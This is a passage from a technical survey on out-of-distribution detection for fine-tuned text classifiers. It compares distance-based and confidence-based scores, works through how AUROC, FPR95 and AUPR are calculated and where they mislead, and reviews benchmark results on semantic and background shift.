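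A user may not want a high AUROC on background shift, since a classifier trained on SST-2 labels most IMDb reviews correctly. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting shifted inputs as the cautious choice where errors have serious consequences.

#### Why fine-tuning removes the useful information

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning erases information about general properties of text that don't help predict the labels. They saved copies of RoBERTa during training on SST-2 and tested how well a simple classifier could use each copy's vectors to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As training went on, both properties became harder to predict, and the AUROC for detecting IMDb reviews fell.

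Two quantities can decline together during training without one causing the other, so the researchers also tried ways of preserving the pretrained features. The most effective was to train the new head alone before training the whole network. This changes the lower layers less because the head no longer has random weights when their training begins. It reduced the share of OOD texts accepted under background shift from 81% to 60%, which supports the causal explanation, but raised it from 34% to 42% under semantic shift. Even under background shift, most of the increase caused by fine-tuning remained, since the unmodified pretrained model accepted 30%.

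Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early instead. On IMDb, training for ten epochs rather than one raised accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered AUROC by almost six. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would lower accuracy by 6.7 points. Freezing RoBERTa and training only a head on top was worse, reaching 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

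#### Using both models

A pretrained model cannot classify, so a system that uses its distances must also run the fine-tuned classifier. This requires two models in memory and two passes per text, so the method is not a single-pass score. Chen and colleagues trace the pretrained Mahalanobis detector to *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021), which used Mahalanobis distances to detect OOD texts when the ID texts had no labels.

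Since the second pass is needed anyway, Chen and colleagues combine the distances from both models into a score called GNOME. The two distances have different scales, so GNOME standardizes each using its mean and standard deviation on ID validation texts, then averages the results. The table shows the share of OOD texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID texts, so lower is better.

| Method | Passes | Background shift | Semantic shift |
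|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned model | 1 | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained model | 1, plus one to classify | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis, two fine-tuned models | 2 | 81.4 | 30.8 |
| Mahalanobis, five fine-tuned models | 5 | 80.6 | 30.1 |
| GNOME | 2 | 36.9 | 36.1 |

GNOME is slightly worse than the better single model under each shift, but it avoids the large failures of both. Adding more fine-tuned models barely helps with background shift, presumably because each has lost the same information. For a user who expects only new topics from the same source, the fine-tuned model alone does a little better than GNOME.

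### Which layer and which tokens

A distance score can use any vector that the network produces. Uppaal and colleagues used the first-token vector before the dense layer of RoBERTa's classification head, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the one after it. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and RTE as OOD, the vector before the dense layer gave a Mahalanobis AUROC of 94.5% and the one after it gave 92.7%. For new NewsCategory sections, the vector after the dense layer scored a point higher. Two papers can therefore report different results for "Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate layer" and both be correct.

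Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, argue that every layer holds useful information. Their method, TRUSTED, averages a text's vectors over all layers and measures how central the average is among the training texts that the classifier assigns to the same class. The measure of centrality is a data depth, which they estimate as follows:

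1. Draw many random directions.
2. Project the new text's vector and the training vectors onto each direction.
3. Find the share of training texts on each side of the new text and keep the smaller share.
4. Average these shares over all directions.

A text in the middle of the training data gets a depth near 0.5, and one beyond all the training texts in every direction gets 0. The OOD score is the negative of the depth. The score uses only ranks, so it needs no covariance matrix and assumes no particular distribution.

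The experiments tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on the four training sets of Zhou and colleagues, with three seeds and five checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent over 1,440 configurations.

| Vector | Mahalanobis | Data depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 90.4 | 96.1 |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2 | 97.0 |

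MSP averaged 89.7% and the energy score 89.9%. Combining layers improves detection with the depth score but worsens it with the Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that vectors combined from several layers no longer follow a normal distribution, which would harm only the Mahalanobis distance.

The depth score cannot work by magnifying low-variance directions, as the Mahalanobis distance does. In the two-dimensional example, a deviation of (0, 1) is ten standard deviations out in the second direction. Along a random direction at 45°, which mixes both components, the same deviation is only one standard deviation out, so about 16% of normally distributed training texts would lie beyond it. Any separation that the averaged layers add must therefore appear as a shift of OOD texts along many directions, not only a few low-variance ones.

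TRUSTED does not always beat the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. With TREC-10 as ID, the Mahalanobis distance reached 99.0% and TRUSTED 97.6%, while with SST-2 they reached 86.3% and 93.8%. On RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same AUROC as MSP (91.7% against 91.4%), whereas Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap. Part of the difference may come from the test sets, because Colombo and colleagues count SST-2 and IMDb as out-of-distribution for each other and Zhou and colleagues do not. Distances computed from a fine-tuned model do badly on this kind of background shift.

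*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an importance weight for each layer of a pretrained transformer, combines the layers using these weights, and computes the Mahalanobis distance in the combined space. Unequal weights could avoid the harm that Colombo and colleagues saw from a plain average. Wei and colleagues also find that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters, balances accuracy and OOD detection well. This fits the evidence that changing the whole network destroys useful features.

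The choice of tokens also affects detection. When Chen and colleagues replaced the first-token vector of pretrained RoBERTa with the average over all tokens in the last layer, the share of OOD texts accepted fell from 71% to 56% under semantic shift but rose from 30% to 36% under background shift. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between the two vectors, but they compared them on pairs where both were already close to 100%.

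Averaging also removes the differences between tokens. Two tokens with values 1 and −1 have the same average as two tokens with value 0, so a text with a few very unusual words can look ordinary. AP-OOD, presented at ICLR 2026, pools token-level information more flexibly, though its tests use summarisation and translation models instead of classifiers.

In decoder language models, which generate text from left to right, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. If every input starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is identical for every text, and any distance computed from it has an AUROC of exactly 50%. The last token's vector or an average over the tokens' vectors avoids this problem, and the distance formulas stay the same. The trade-off between background and semantic shift comes from experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, where tokens also receive information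 from later tokens, and its size may be different in a decoder.

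## Calculating AUROC and the measures reported beside it

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows what share of OOD texts a detector catches at each rate of false alarms. The calculation needs the scores of some ID and some OOD test texts, and a record of which is which:

1. Pool all the scores.
2. Start with a threshold above the highest score, then lower it to each distinct score in turn. Flag every text that scores at or above the threshold.
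3. At each threshold, compute the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of OOD texts flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of ID texts flagged.
4. Plot the TPR against the FPR, join the points with straight lines and take the area underneath.

Suppose four ID texts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD texts score 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
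|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve moves up when the threshold reaches an OOD text and to the right when it reaches an ID text. At 0.6 it reaches one of each, so the curve moves diagonally. The area under the curve consists of four vertical strips, each 0.25 wide, with average heights of 0.375, 0.75, 1 and 1. The total area is 0.25 × (0.375 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.78125, so the AUROC is 78.1%. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the same calculation, written as a sum of trapezoids, with OOD inputs as the positive class.

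### Why the area is a share of pairs

Each strip belongs to one ID text. When the threshold reaches that text, the curve moves right by 1/n_ID, where n_ID is the number of ID texts. The height of the curve at that point is the share of OOD texts with a higher score. If an OOD text has exactly the same score, the diagonal line adds half of that text's share to the average height. Adding up the strips gives

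AUROC = (number of pairs with OOD above ID + ½ × number of tied pairs) / (n_ID × n_OOD).

In the example, the ID texts at 0.1 and 0.2 score below all four OOD texts, and the one at 0.3 scores below three. The one at 0.6 scores below one OOD text and ties with another. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 1.5 = 12.5 of 16 pairs, or 78.1% again.

The numerator is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out this identity and also interprets the area as the average TPR if every FPR from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

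Large test sets have too many pairs to compare one by one. One test set in the benchmark by Baran and colleagues has 39,688 ID and 48,522 OOD texts, or 1.9 billion pairs. A much faster method is to sort all the texts from lowest to highest score, give tied texts their average rank, add up the ranks of the OOD texts and subtract n_OOD(n_OOD + 1)/2. In the example, the OOD ranks are 3, 5, 6.5 and 8, so the result is 22.5 − 10 = 12.5, the same count as before.

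### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, any strictly increasing transformation, such as multiplying every energy by 10, leaves it unchanged.

The proportion of OOD texts doesn't affect the AUROC. The TPR is calculated only from OOD texts and the FPR only from ID texts, so copying every OOD text ten times doesn't change the ROC curve. Jelenić and colleagues subsampled their OOD texts to match the size of each ID test set. Using fewer texts makes the AUROC estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

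### Values below 50%

Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A sign error is therefore the first thing to check when a score that should work has an AUROC far below 50% on every OOD set.

A score with the right sign can also have an AUROC below 50% on some dataset pairs. In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, DICE has an AUROC of 26.8% with Yelp reviews as ID and IMDb reviews as OOD, but 84.6% with IMDb as ID and SST-2 as OOD. Reversing its sign would raise the first result to 73.2% and lower the second to 15.4%.

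In their results with IMDb as ID and Yelp as OOD, KL-matching has an AUROC of 32.0%, compared with 76.0% for MSP, probably because it can give higher OOD scores to texts the classifier is more confident about. KL-matching stores the average class probabilities for each class and scores a text by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its own probabilities from the nearest average. Suppose the average for positive reviews is (0.98, 0.02). A text with exactly these probabilities scores 0, one with (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.30, and one with (0.999, 0.001) scores 0.016. The third text therefore ranks as more OOD than the first, whereas MSP ranks it as less OOD. If the classifier is extremely confident on most ID reviews and gives many OOD reviews probabilities close to the average, KL-matching puts most pairs of ID and OOD reviews in the wrong order.

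Hand notes that swapping a classifier's predictions turns an AUROC below 50% into one above 50%. In OOD detection, the score's sign has to be fixed before the test, because choosing it separately for each OOD set would use information that a deployed detector doesn't have.

### Ties

Ties are common when a classifier is so confident that many probabilities round to 1. Suppose the probability rounds to 1 for 80% of the ID texts and 50% of the OOD texts. Then 40% of all pairs tie, and they add 20 points to the AUROC whatever the order of the unrounded values. If the unrounded values ranked 70% of these pairs correctly, they would add 28 points, so rounding lowers the AUROC by 8 points.

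Code that handles ties wrongly can cause larger errors. In the small example, counting the tied pair as wrong gives 75.0%, and counting it as right gives 81.3%. If a program sorts the texts and draws the curve one text at a time, the result depends on the order of tied texts in the file. A score that is the same for every text would then get an AUROC of 100% if the OOD texts come first and 0% if they come last. Hand's remedy is to draw a single diagonal line for tied texts, as above, which gives 50% in this case.

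### FPR95 depends on the positive class

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It describes one point on the ROC curve, and that point depends on which class is called positive.

| Positive class | The threshold | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | catches 95% of OOD texts | Share of ID texts flagged by mistake |
| ID | accepts 95% of ID texts | Share of OOD texts accepted by mistake |

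Each group in the example has only four texts, so a TPR of at least 95% requires identifying all four positives. If OOD is the positive class, this requires a threshold of 0.25, which also flags the ID texts at 0.3 and 0.6, so FPR95 is 50%. If ID is the positive class, it requires accepting scores up to 0.6, which also accepts three of the four OOD texts, so FPR95 is 75%. AUROC is 78.1% in both cases, provided that the score's sign is reversed when ID is the positive class.

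*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as positive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found papers that use each convention and some that don't state which they use. They warn that FPR95 can refer to different measures in different papers. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' results on SST-2 give the share of film reviews flagged by mistake, while Zhou and colleagues' results give the share of OOD texts accepted.

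Baran and colleagues don't state which class is positive for FPR95, but their results suggest that it is ID. On a two-class task, KL-matching and MSP rank the least confident texts in nearly the same order and differ mainly on the confident ones. If ID is positive, the threshold accepts 95% of ID texts and flags only the least confident 5%, so the two scores should have nearly the same FPR95. If OOD were positive, the threshold would have to flag 95% of OOD texts, including many confident ones, and the two scores would differ. The reported FPR95 values for the two scores are within 0.3 points of each other on all six pairs of sentiment datasets. With IMDb as ID and Yelp as OOD, both are 92.3%, although the AUROCs differ by 44 points.

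### AUPR-IN depends on the mix of texts

AUPR-IN is the area under the precision-recall curve with ID as the positive class. Recall is the share of ID texts that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted texts that are ID. A common way to compute the area is to accept texts one at a time from the lowest score to the highest, record the precision after each ID text, and average the recorded values.

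In the example, the precision is 1/1 at the first ID text, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, because the detector has also accepted the OOD text at 0.25. At 0.6 the detector accepts the last ID text and the OOD text tied with it, so the precision is 4/7. The average of these four precisions is 83.0%. The corresponding area with OOD as the positive class, AUPR-OUT, is 77.1%.

If each OOD text appears ten times instead of once, AUROC and both versions of FPR95 stay the same, but the last two precisions fall to 3/13 and 4/34, and AUPR-IN drops from 83.0% to 58.7%. The detector is no worse. AUPR-IN drops because the test set contains more OOD texts for the detector to accept by mistake.

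The same effect explains a contrast in Baran and colleagues' MSP results. Both rows use 39,688 news headlines as the ID texts.

| OOD texts | Number | AUROC | AUPR-IN | AUPR-IN by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on other topics | 48,522 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 45.0 |
| Tweets | 3,184 | 74.8 | 97.3 | 92.6 |

The chance level for AUPR-IN is the share of ID texts in the test set, since a detector that accepts texts at random gets this precision on average. If more than 92.3% of the test texts are ID, an AUPR-IN of 97.3% is less than five points above chance.

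By a rough calculation, the mix accounts for nearly all of the gap. At a precision of 97.3%, the detector accepts 2.8 tweets for every 100 headlines. The set of other headlines is 15.2 times as large as the set of tweets. If the set of tweets were that large, the detector would accept about 42 tweets for every 100 headlines, and its precision would be about 70%, close to the 71.7% for the other headlines. The calculation is rough because it treats AUPR-IN as a single precision, when it is an average of many.

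Precision is useful when the test set has the same mix of ID and OOD texts as the system will receive. In an OOD test, the mix usually reflects the sizes of the available datasets. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that, contrary to a widespread view, the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare. They also show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. If ID is the positive class, those subgroups are the kinds of text that are mostly ID in the test set.

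### Two curves with the same area

Two scores can have the same AUROC and suit different uses. Suppose score A ranks 60% of OOD texts above every ID text but can't distinguish the other 40% from ID texts. Its ROC curve rises vertically to a TPR of 0.6 and then climbs slowly to the top right corner, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. Score B ranks 60% of ID texts below every OOD text but can't distinguish the other 40% from OOD texts. Its curve climbs steadily to a TPR of 1 at an FPR of 0.4 and stays there, which also gives an AUROC of 0.8.

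| FPR | TPR of score A | TPR of score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 62.0% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 100% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 29%. If reviewers can check only 5% of ordinary texts, A is better because it catches five times as many OOD texts as B at that rate. B is better if missing an OOD text would be very harmful and reviewers can check 40% of ordinary texts.

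FPR95 distinguishes the two scores, but which one does better depends on the positive class. FPR95 is 87.5% for A and 38% for B when OOD is the positive class, and the values are swapped when ID is. If a paper reports FPR95 without naming the positive class, readers can't tell which score suits them.

ROC curves also cross in practice. When Baran and colleagues used Yelp reviews as OOD for the news headline classifier, ViM had a higher AUROC than KL-matching (92.9% against 88.9%) but a much worse FPR95 (63.3% against 30.2%). ViM's curve has the larger area but is worse at one point, so the two curves must cross. Hand expects crossings to be common because researchers mostly compare classifiers with similar performance. He cites a 1998 study that found a classifier whose curve was best throughout on only one of ten datasets.

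One remedy is to compute the area over a limited range of FPRs, such as 0 to 5%. Hand describes these partial areas as a response to some error rates being more relevant than others. Results from papers that use different ranges can't be compared.

### Hand's objection and a reply

Hand considers crossing curves a well-known weakness and raises a deeper objection, which concerns the cost of errors. Let a missed OOD text cost c and a false alarm cost 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. Write π_I and π_O for the shares of ID and OOD texts in the test set. The expected cost at threshold t is

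c × π_O × (share of OOD texts below t) + (1 − c) × π_I × (share of ID texts above t).

If the score distributions are smooth and the ROC curve is concave, each c has one best threshold, t. Flagging the texts that score exactly t should give the same expected loss as accepting them, which happens when c equals the proportion of ID texts among them. For example, if 90% of the texts with a certain score are ID, that score is the best threshold when a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm.

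The right c is rarely known, so one might average the minimum cost over a range of values. Hand shows that if the thresholds are weighted by how often each score occurs in the test set, the average is

2 π_I π_O (1 − AUROC).

Ranking detectors by AUROC is then the same as ranking them by this average cost. But the weighting of thresholds implies a weighting of c that depends on the detector. If the test set is balanced and the score is useless, half the texts scoring at any given threshold are ID, so all the weight falls on c = 0.5. A score that separates the groups well puts most of the weight near 0 and 1. Hand calls this incoherent, since the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm is a property of the problem and should not change with the detector.

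Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same weights for every detector. By default, these weights follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is highest at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. H runs from 0 for identical score distributions to 1 for perfect separation. Unlike AUROC, H depends on the proportions of the two classes, which Hand considers necessary in a measure of cost. This is a drawback for OOD detection, because the proportion of OOD texts in a test set is weak evidence of how many a deployed system will receive.

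Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that the user always finds the best threshold. They drop this assumption. A text drawn at random from the test set supplies the threshold, and c is drawn separately, with all values equally likely. If there are as many OOD texts as ID texts, the expected cost is

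(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4,

on a scale where it equals the error rate when both kinds of error cost the same. The weights on c are now the same for every detector. The extra 1/4 is the price of poor thresholds, which even a perfect ranking has to pay.

This version doesn't describe real use either, because nobody would choose a threshold by picking a random text. But Flach and colleagues are right that assuming the best threshold is optimistic, particularly in OOD detection, where the user rarely has examples of the OOD texts to come. Hand's objection applies when someone treats a higher AUROC as proof of a lower cost in use. Flach and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to AUROC as the probability of ranking a pair correctly, which involves no costs.

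### The width of the gap and the choice of threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are. It is 100% if all ID texts score below 0.1 and all OOD texts above 0.9, but also if the groups meet at 0.5 without overlapping. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 works in the first case, while only 0.5 works in the second, where a small shift in the scores would cause errors.

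Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), plots the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of OOD inputs missed) against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and a random detector gets 0.5. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false positive curve is simply the mean ID score, and the area under the false negative curve is 1 minus the mean OOD score. So

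AUTC = ½ − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)/2.

In the example, the means are 0.3 and 0.5625, which gives an AUTC of 0.369. Halving every score would raise it to 0.434, even though halving the threshold as well would give the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and requires scores between 0 and 1. This is a serious problem when comparing energy, Mahalanobis distance and MSP, because the result would depend on how one mapped the first two into that range. They also leave open whether a wider gap between the means leads to more reliable detection.

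Their criticism of how researchers set thresholds is more important for comparing text scores. FPR95 with OOD as positive uses a different threshold for each OOD set, whereas a deployed system has one threshold for all inputs. To show the effect, they tested two image detectors trained on CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, the method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ID photos, ODIN missed 4% of the photos from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, but 51% of the house numbers from SVHN. With a threshold chosen for the house numbers, it missed only 18.5% of them but also flagged 18.5% of ID photos. ODIN's AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, and a reader could not infer the 51% miss rate from that figure.

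### Why AUROC remains the main measure

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper on OOD detection that left out AUROC, and Jelenić and colleagues use it as their main measure for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. One reason to keep reporting it is that a new result without an AUROC is hard to compare with earlier ones. AUROC also has no parameters to choose, so everyone with the same scores gets the same value. It doesn't depend on the units of the score, unlike AUTC, or on the proportion of OOD examples in the test set, unlike AUPR-IN and the H measure.

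These properties suit a study comparing how well scores rank texts before anyone has decided how many false alarms to allow. They don't help a company that already knows its reviewers can check 5% of ordinary texts. That company needs the share of OOD texts caught when 5% of ID texts are wrongly flagged, using one threshold for all OOD sets. This share equals 1 minus FPR95 when ID is the positive class, so readers can calculate it from many existing papers, provided the positive class is stated.

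## Choosing the out-of-distribution texts

An AUROC describes one score on one pair of test sets, and it can vary widely with the choice of OOD texts. In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, negative MSP on the same news classifiers has an AUROC of 96.6% when the OOD texts are film reviews and 59.0% when they are scrambled headlines.

### Semantic and background shift

Some features of a text help to predict its label and others don't. In a film review, the word "gripping" helps to predict the sentiment, while sentence length and mentions of the director's name do not. A semantic shift, such as the appearance of a new topic, changes the predictive features, and a background shift changes the others.

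*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses this division to compare two approaches on 14 pairs of English datasets. Calibration methods, such as MSP, rely on the classifier's confidence. Density estimation trains a language model on the ID texts to predict each word from the words before it. A new text counts as OOD if the model gives it a low probability. Density estimation consistently beat calibration under background shift and did worse under semantic shift.

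A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a language model trained on film reviews gives each word of a typical film review a probability of 1/50, so that −log p averages 3.9. A review in a different style might lower the probability of every word to 1/200, which raises the average to 5.3. If a 20-word text in the usual style instead contains one unfamiliar word, with a −log p of 9, the average rises only to 4.2. But the class may depend on that one word, and a classifier can become much less confident when the word is unfamiliar.

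Jelenić and colleagues call energy a density-based method, but it uses only the classifier's logits, without a language model. The Mahalanobis distance computed with a pretrained model is closer to density estimation. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it also detected background shift better than semantic shift.

### Five ways to build a test set

| Construction | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
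| Held-out classes | Train on seven news topics, test on ten others | The topic, but not the source |
| Another source for the same task | Train on film reviews, test on restaurant reviews | The source and subject, but not the labels |
| An unrelated corpus | Train on headlines, test on film reviews | Topic, task, source and usually length |
| Another language | Train on English headlines, test on text in other languages | Nearly all the wording |
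| Shuffled words | Train on headlines, test on random words from headlines | Sentence structure, but not vocabulary or length |

Holding out some of a dataset's classes from fine-tuning gives the cleanest semantic shift, because all the texts share one source and format. For a sentiment classifier, reviews from another site give a background shift, since the labels "positive" and "negative" still apply. An unrelated corpus differs from the training data in several ways at once, so a high AUROC doesn't show which difference the score detected.

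RoBERTa's tokeniser breaks foreign words into pieces from its usual vocabulary, so only the combinations of tokens are unusual. Baran and colleagues, however, describe the tokens in foreign text as ones the model has never encountered.

Near-OOD and far-OOD are looser terms. Baran and colleagues judge similarity "in a human-intuitive way", by theme, task and whether the sentences are correct, without measuring it. The labels also apply to a pair of datasets. Yelp's customer reviews are far-OOD for a headline classifier, but Jelenić and colleagues count them as near-OOD for a classifier trained on film reviews.

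### One news classifier, eight OOD sets

Baran and colleagues tested eight scores on RoBERTa-base in two scenarios. They fine-tuned every classifier with five random seeds for at most 100 epochs, stopping after ten epochs without improvement. They used the settings recommended in each score's original paper, such as the cap in ReAct, and did not search for better ones. Those papers mostly tested image classifiers, so a score's poor result may partly reflect settings that don't suit text.

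The ID texts in the first scenario are HuffPost headlines. The researchers merged the dataset's 42 unbalanced classes into 17 and trained on the seven largest, which contain 66,223 headlines, reaching an accuracy of 82.4%. The remaining ten classes and a set of tweets on similar topics make up the near-OOD group. The far-OOD group contains SST-2, Yelp and IMDb. The Distinct-OOD group contains 5,864 texts in nine languages that use the Latin alphabet.

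The words in each shuffled headline are drawn from a pool of all the words in its news category, and the headline keeps its original number of words. This changes which words appear together as well as their order. A shuffled headline about politics contains words from many political headlines, so it doesn't describe any single event.

The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent. The ID headlines average 10 words.

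| Score | Held-out news | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Other languages | Shuffled ID news | Shuffled held-out news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average words* | *10* | *30* | *10* | *133* | *231* | *19* | *10* | *10* |
| MSP | 74.2 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 95.3 | 96.6 | 95.1 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 84.9 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 84.5 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 60.0 | 84.7 |
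| GradNorm | 77.2 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 60.5 | 85.0 |
| KL-matching | 62.9 | 54.0 | 67.7 | 88.9 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 68.5 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 88.7 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 60.7 | 86.1 |

Nearest neighbours is the best score on all eight sets, but IMDb is of little use for comparing the better scores, because energy reaches 99.6% there and nearest neighbours 99.8%. The results on held-out news are further below 100% and vary little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points for MSP, energy and nearest neighbours.

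The held-out headlines remain hard to detect with any score. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID headlines, nearest neighbours also accepts 74% of the held-out ones, and ViM, the best score on this measure, accepts 71.5%.

Held-out news and tweets both count as near-OOD, but the tweets are easier to detect with a distance score such as nearest neighbours. Its AUROC is 80.1% on the news and 92.9% on the tweets, while MSP's is about the same on both, at 74.2% and 74.8%. The tweets differ from the headlines in source as well as topic, and a distance score can detect the difference in source even when the classifier is confident about a tweet's topic.

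IMDb has a higher AUROC than the foreign-language texts for seven of the eight scores, although the paper describes the foreign-language texts as the easiest to detect. The exception is ViM, which falls below MSP on both IMDb and Yelp. Baran and colleagues suggest that ViM works less well on long texts when the classifier was trained on short ones, and that SST-2 is the hardest far-OOD set because its texts are short. Length alone doesn't explain the order among the unshuffled sets, though, since the foreign-language texts are shorter than the tweets and much easier to detect.

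No uncertainty score exceeds 67.6% AUROC on the shuffled ID news. The researchers conclude that transformers still tend to behave like bag-of-words models when they classify text. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning makes swapped words harder to recover from RoBERTa's representations. But topic classification depends little on word order, and "politics" is arguably the right label for a jumble of political words. The low AUROC is a failure only if the system is supposed to reject damaged text, and in that case a separate check for well-formed sentences may work better than an OOD score.

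### Why KL-matching falls behind

DICE and KL-matching do worse than MSP on all eight sets and on all twelve pairs in the second scenario. DICE may do worse partly because positive and negative activations cancel in its averages. KL-matching has a different weakness, which arises because it uses the divergence Σ_c p_c log(p_c / d_c) between a text's class probabilities p and the nearest class average d.

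The method can distinguish common confusions from unusual ones. Suppose a three-class classifier often confuses classes A and B, and its average probabilities for class A are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). A text with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) has a divergence of 0.33 from this average, while one with (0.60, 0.01, 0.39) has a divergence of 1.16. MSP and entropy give the two texts the same score because they have the same probabilities in a different order.

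Scoring a text by how close its probability is to the average can fail because a few hard texts pull the average below the probability of a typical text. If nine out of ten positive reviews get a probability of 0.999 and the tenth gets 0.81, the average is only 0.98. An OOD review with a probability of 0.97 is then closer to the average than the nine typical reviews are, so it ranks as more in-distribution.

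### Held-out newsgroups and other review sites

The second scenario separates semantic from background shift. For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues trained on one group of topics from 20 Newsgroups (computers, politics or sports) and used the other two groups as OOD. They left out the "misc" category because it might overlap with the others. For background shift, they trained on IMDb, SST-2 or Yelp and used the other two as OOD. Each kind of shift therefore has six pairs of training and OOD data. The table gives the mean AUROC over each six, as a percentage.

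| Score | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 |
| ReAct | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| GradNorm | 95.2 | 72.2 |
| KL-matching | 78.2 | 49.7 |
| DICE | 53.3 | 47.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 |

Energy beats MSP on all six semantic pairs, by between 1.2 and 5.1 points, and loses on all six background pairs, by at most 1.1 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of shift, but the number of classes could explain it just as well. The newsgroup classifiers have four or five classes, while the sentiment classifiers have two. With two classes, energy differs from MSP only through the average logit, which training leaves almost unconstrained.

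The tweets offer some evidence on this point. They come from a different source than the news and cover similar topics, so they involve a good deal of background shift, but the classifier has seven classes. Energy beats MSP by ten points on the tweets. A cleaner test would keep the task and the number of classes fixed and change only the source, for example by training on news articles and testing on tweets about exactly the same topics.

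GradNorm scores two points higher than MSP under semantic shift but almost ten points lower under background shift. The number of classes may explain this too, since with two classes GradNorm's ranking depends mostly on the size of the activations.

The averages also hide the effect of swapping the two datasets. Four of the scores show it clearly:

| ID texts | OOD texts | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
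|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | SST-2 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 83.2 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 76.0 | 74.9 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 79.5 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 88.6 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 75.7 | 75.0 | 87.8 | 80.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

A classifier trained on Yelp distinguishes SST-2 texts from Yelp texts much better than one trained on SST-2 does. The difficulty of telling the two datasets apart therefore depends on which one the classifier was trained on, and testing only one direction may give a much higher or lower AUROC than testing the other.

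### The near-OOD tests of BLOOD

Jelenić and colleagues ran one test of each kind. For semantic shift, they trained on the even-numbered classes of 20 Newsgroups and used the odd-numbered ones as OOD. For background shift, they trained on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the source of SST-2, and used Yelp reviews as OOD. The table gives the mean AUROC over five seeds, in per cent, and uses the last-layer version of BLOOD.

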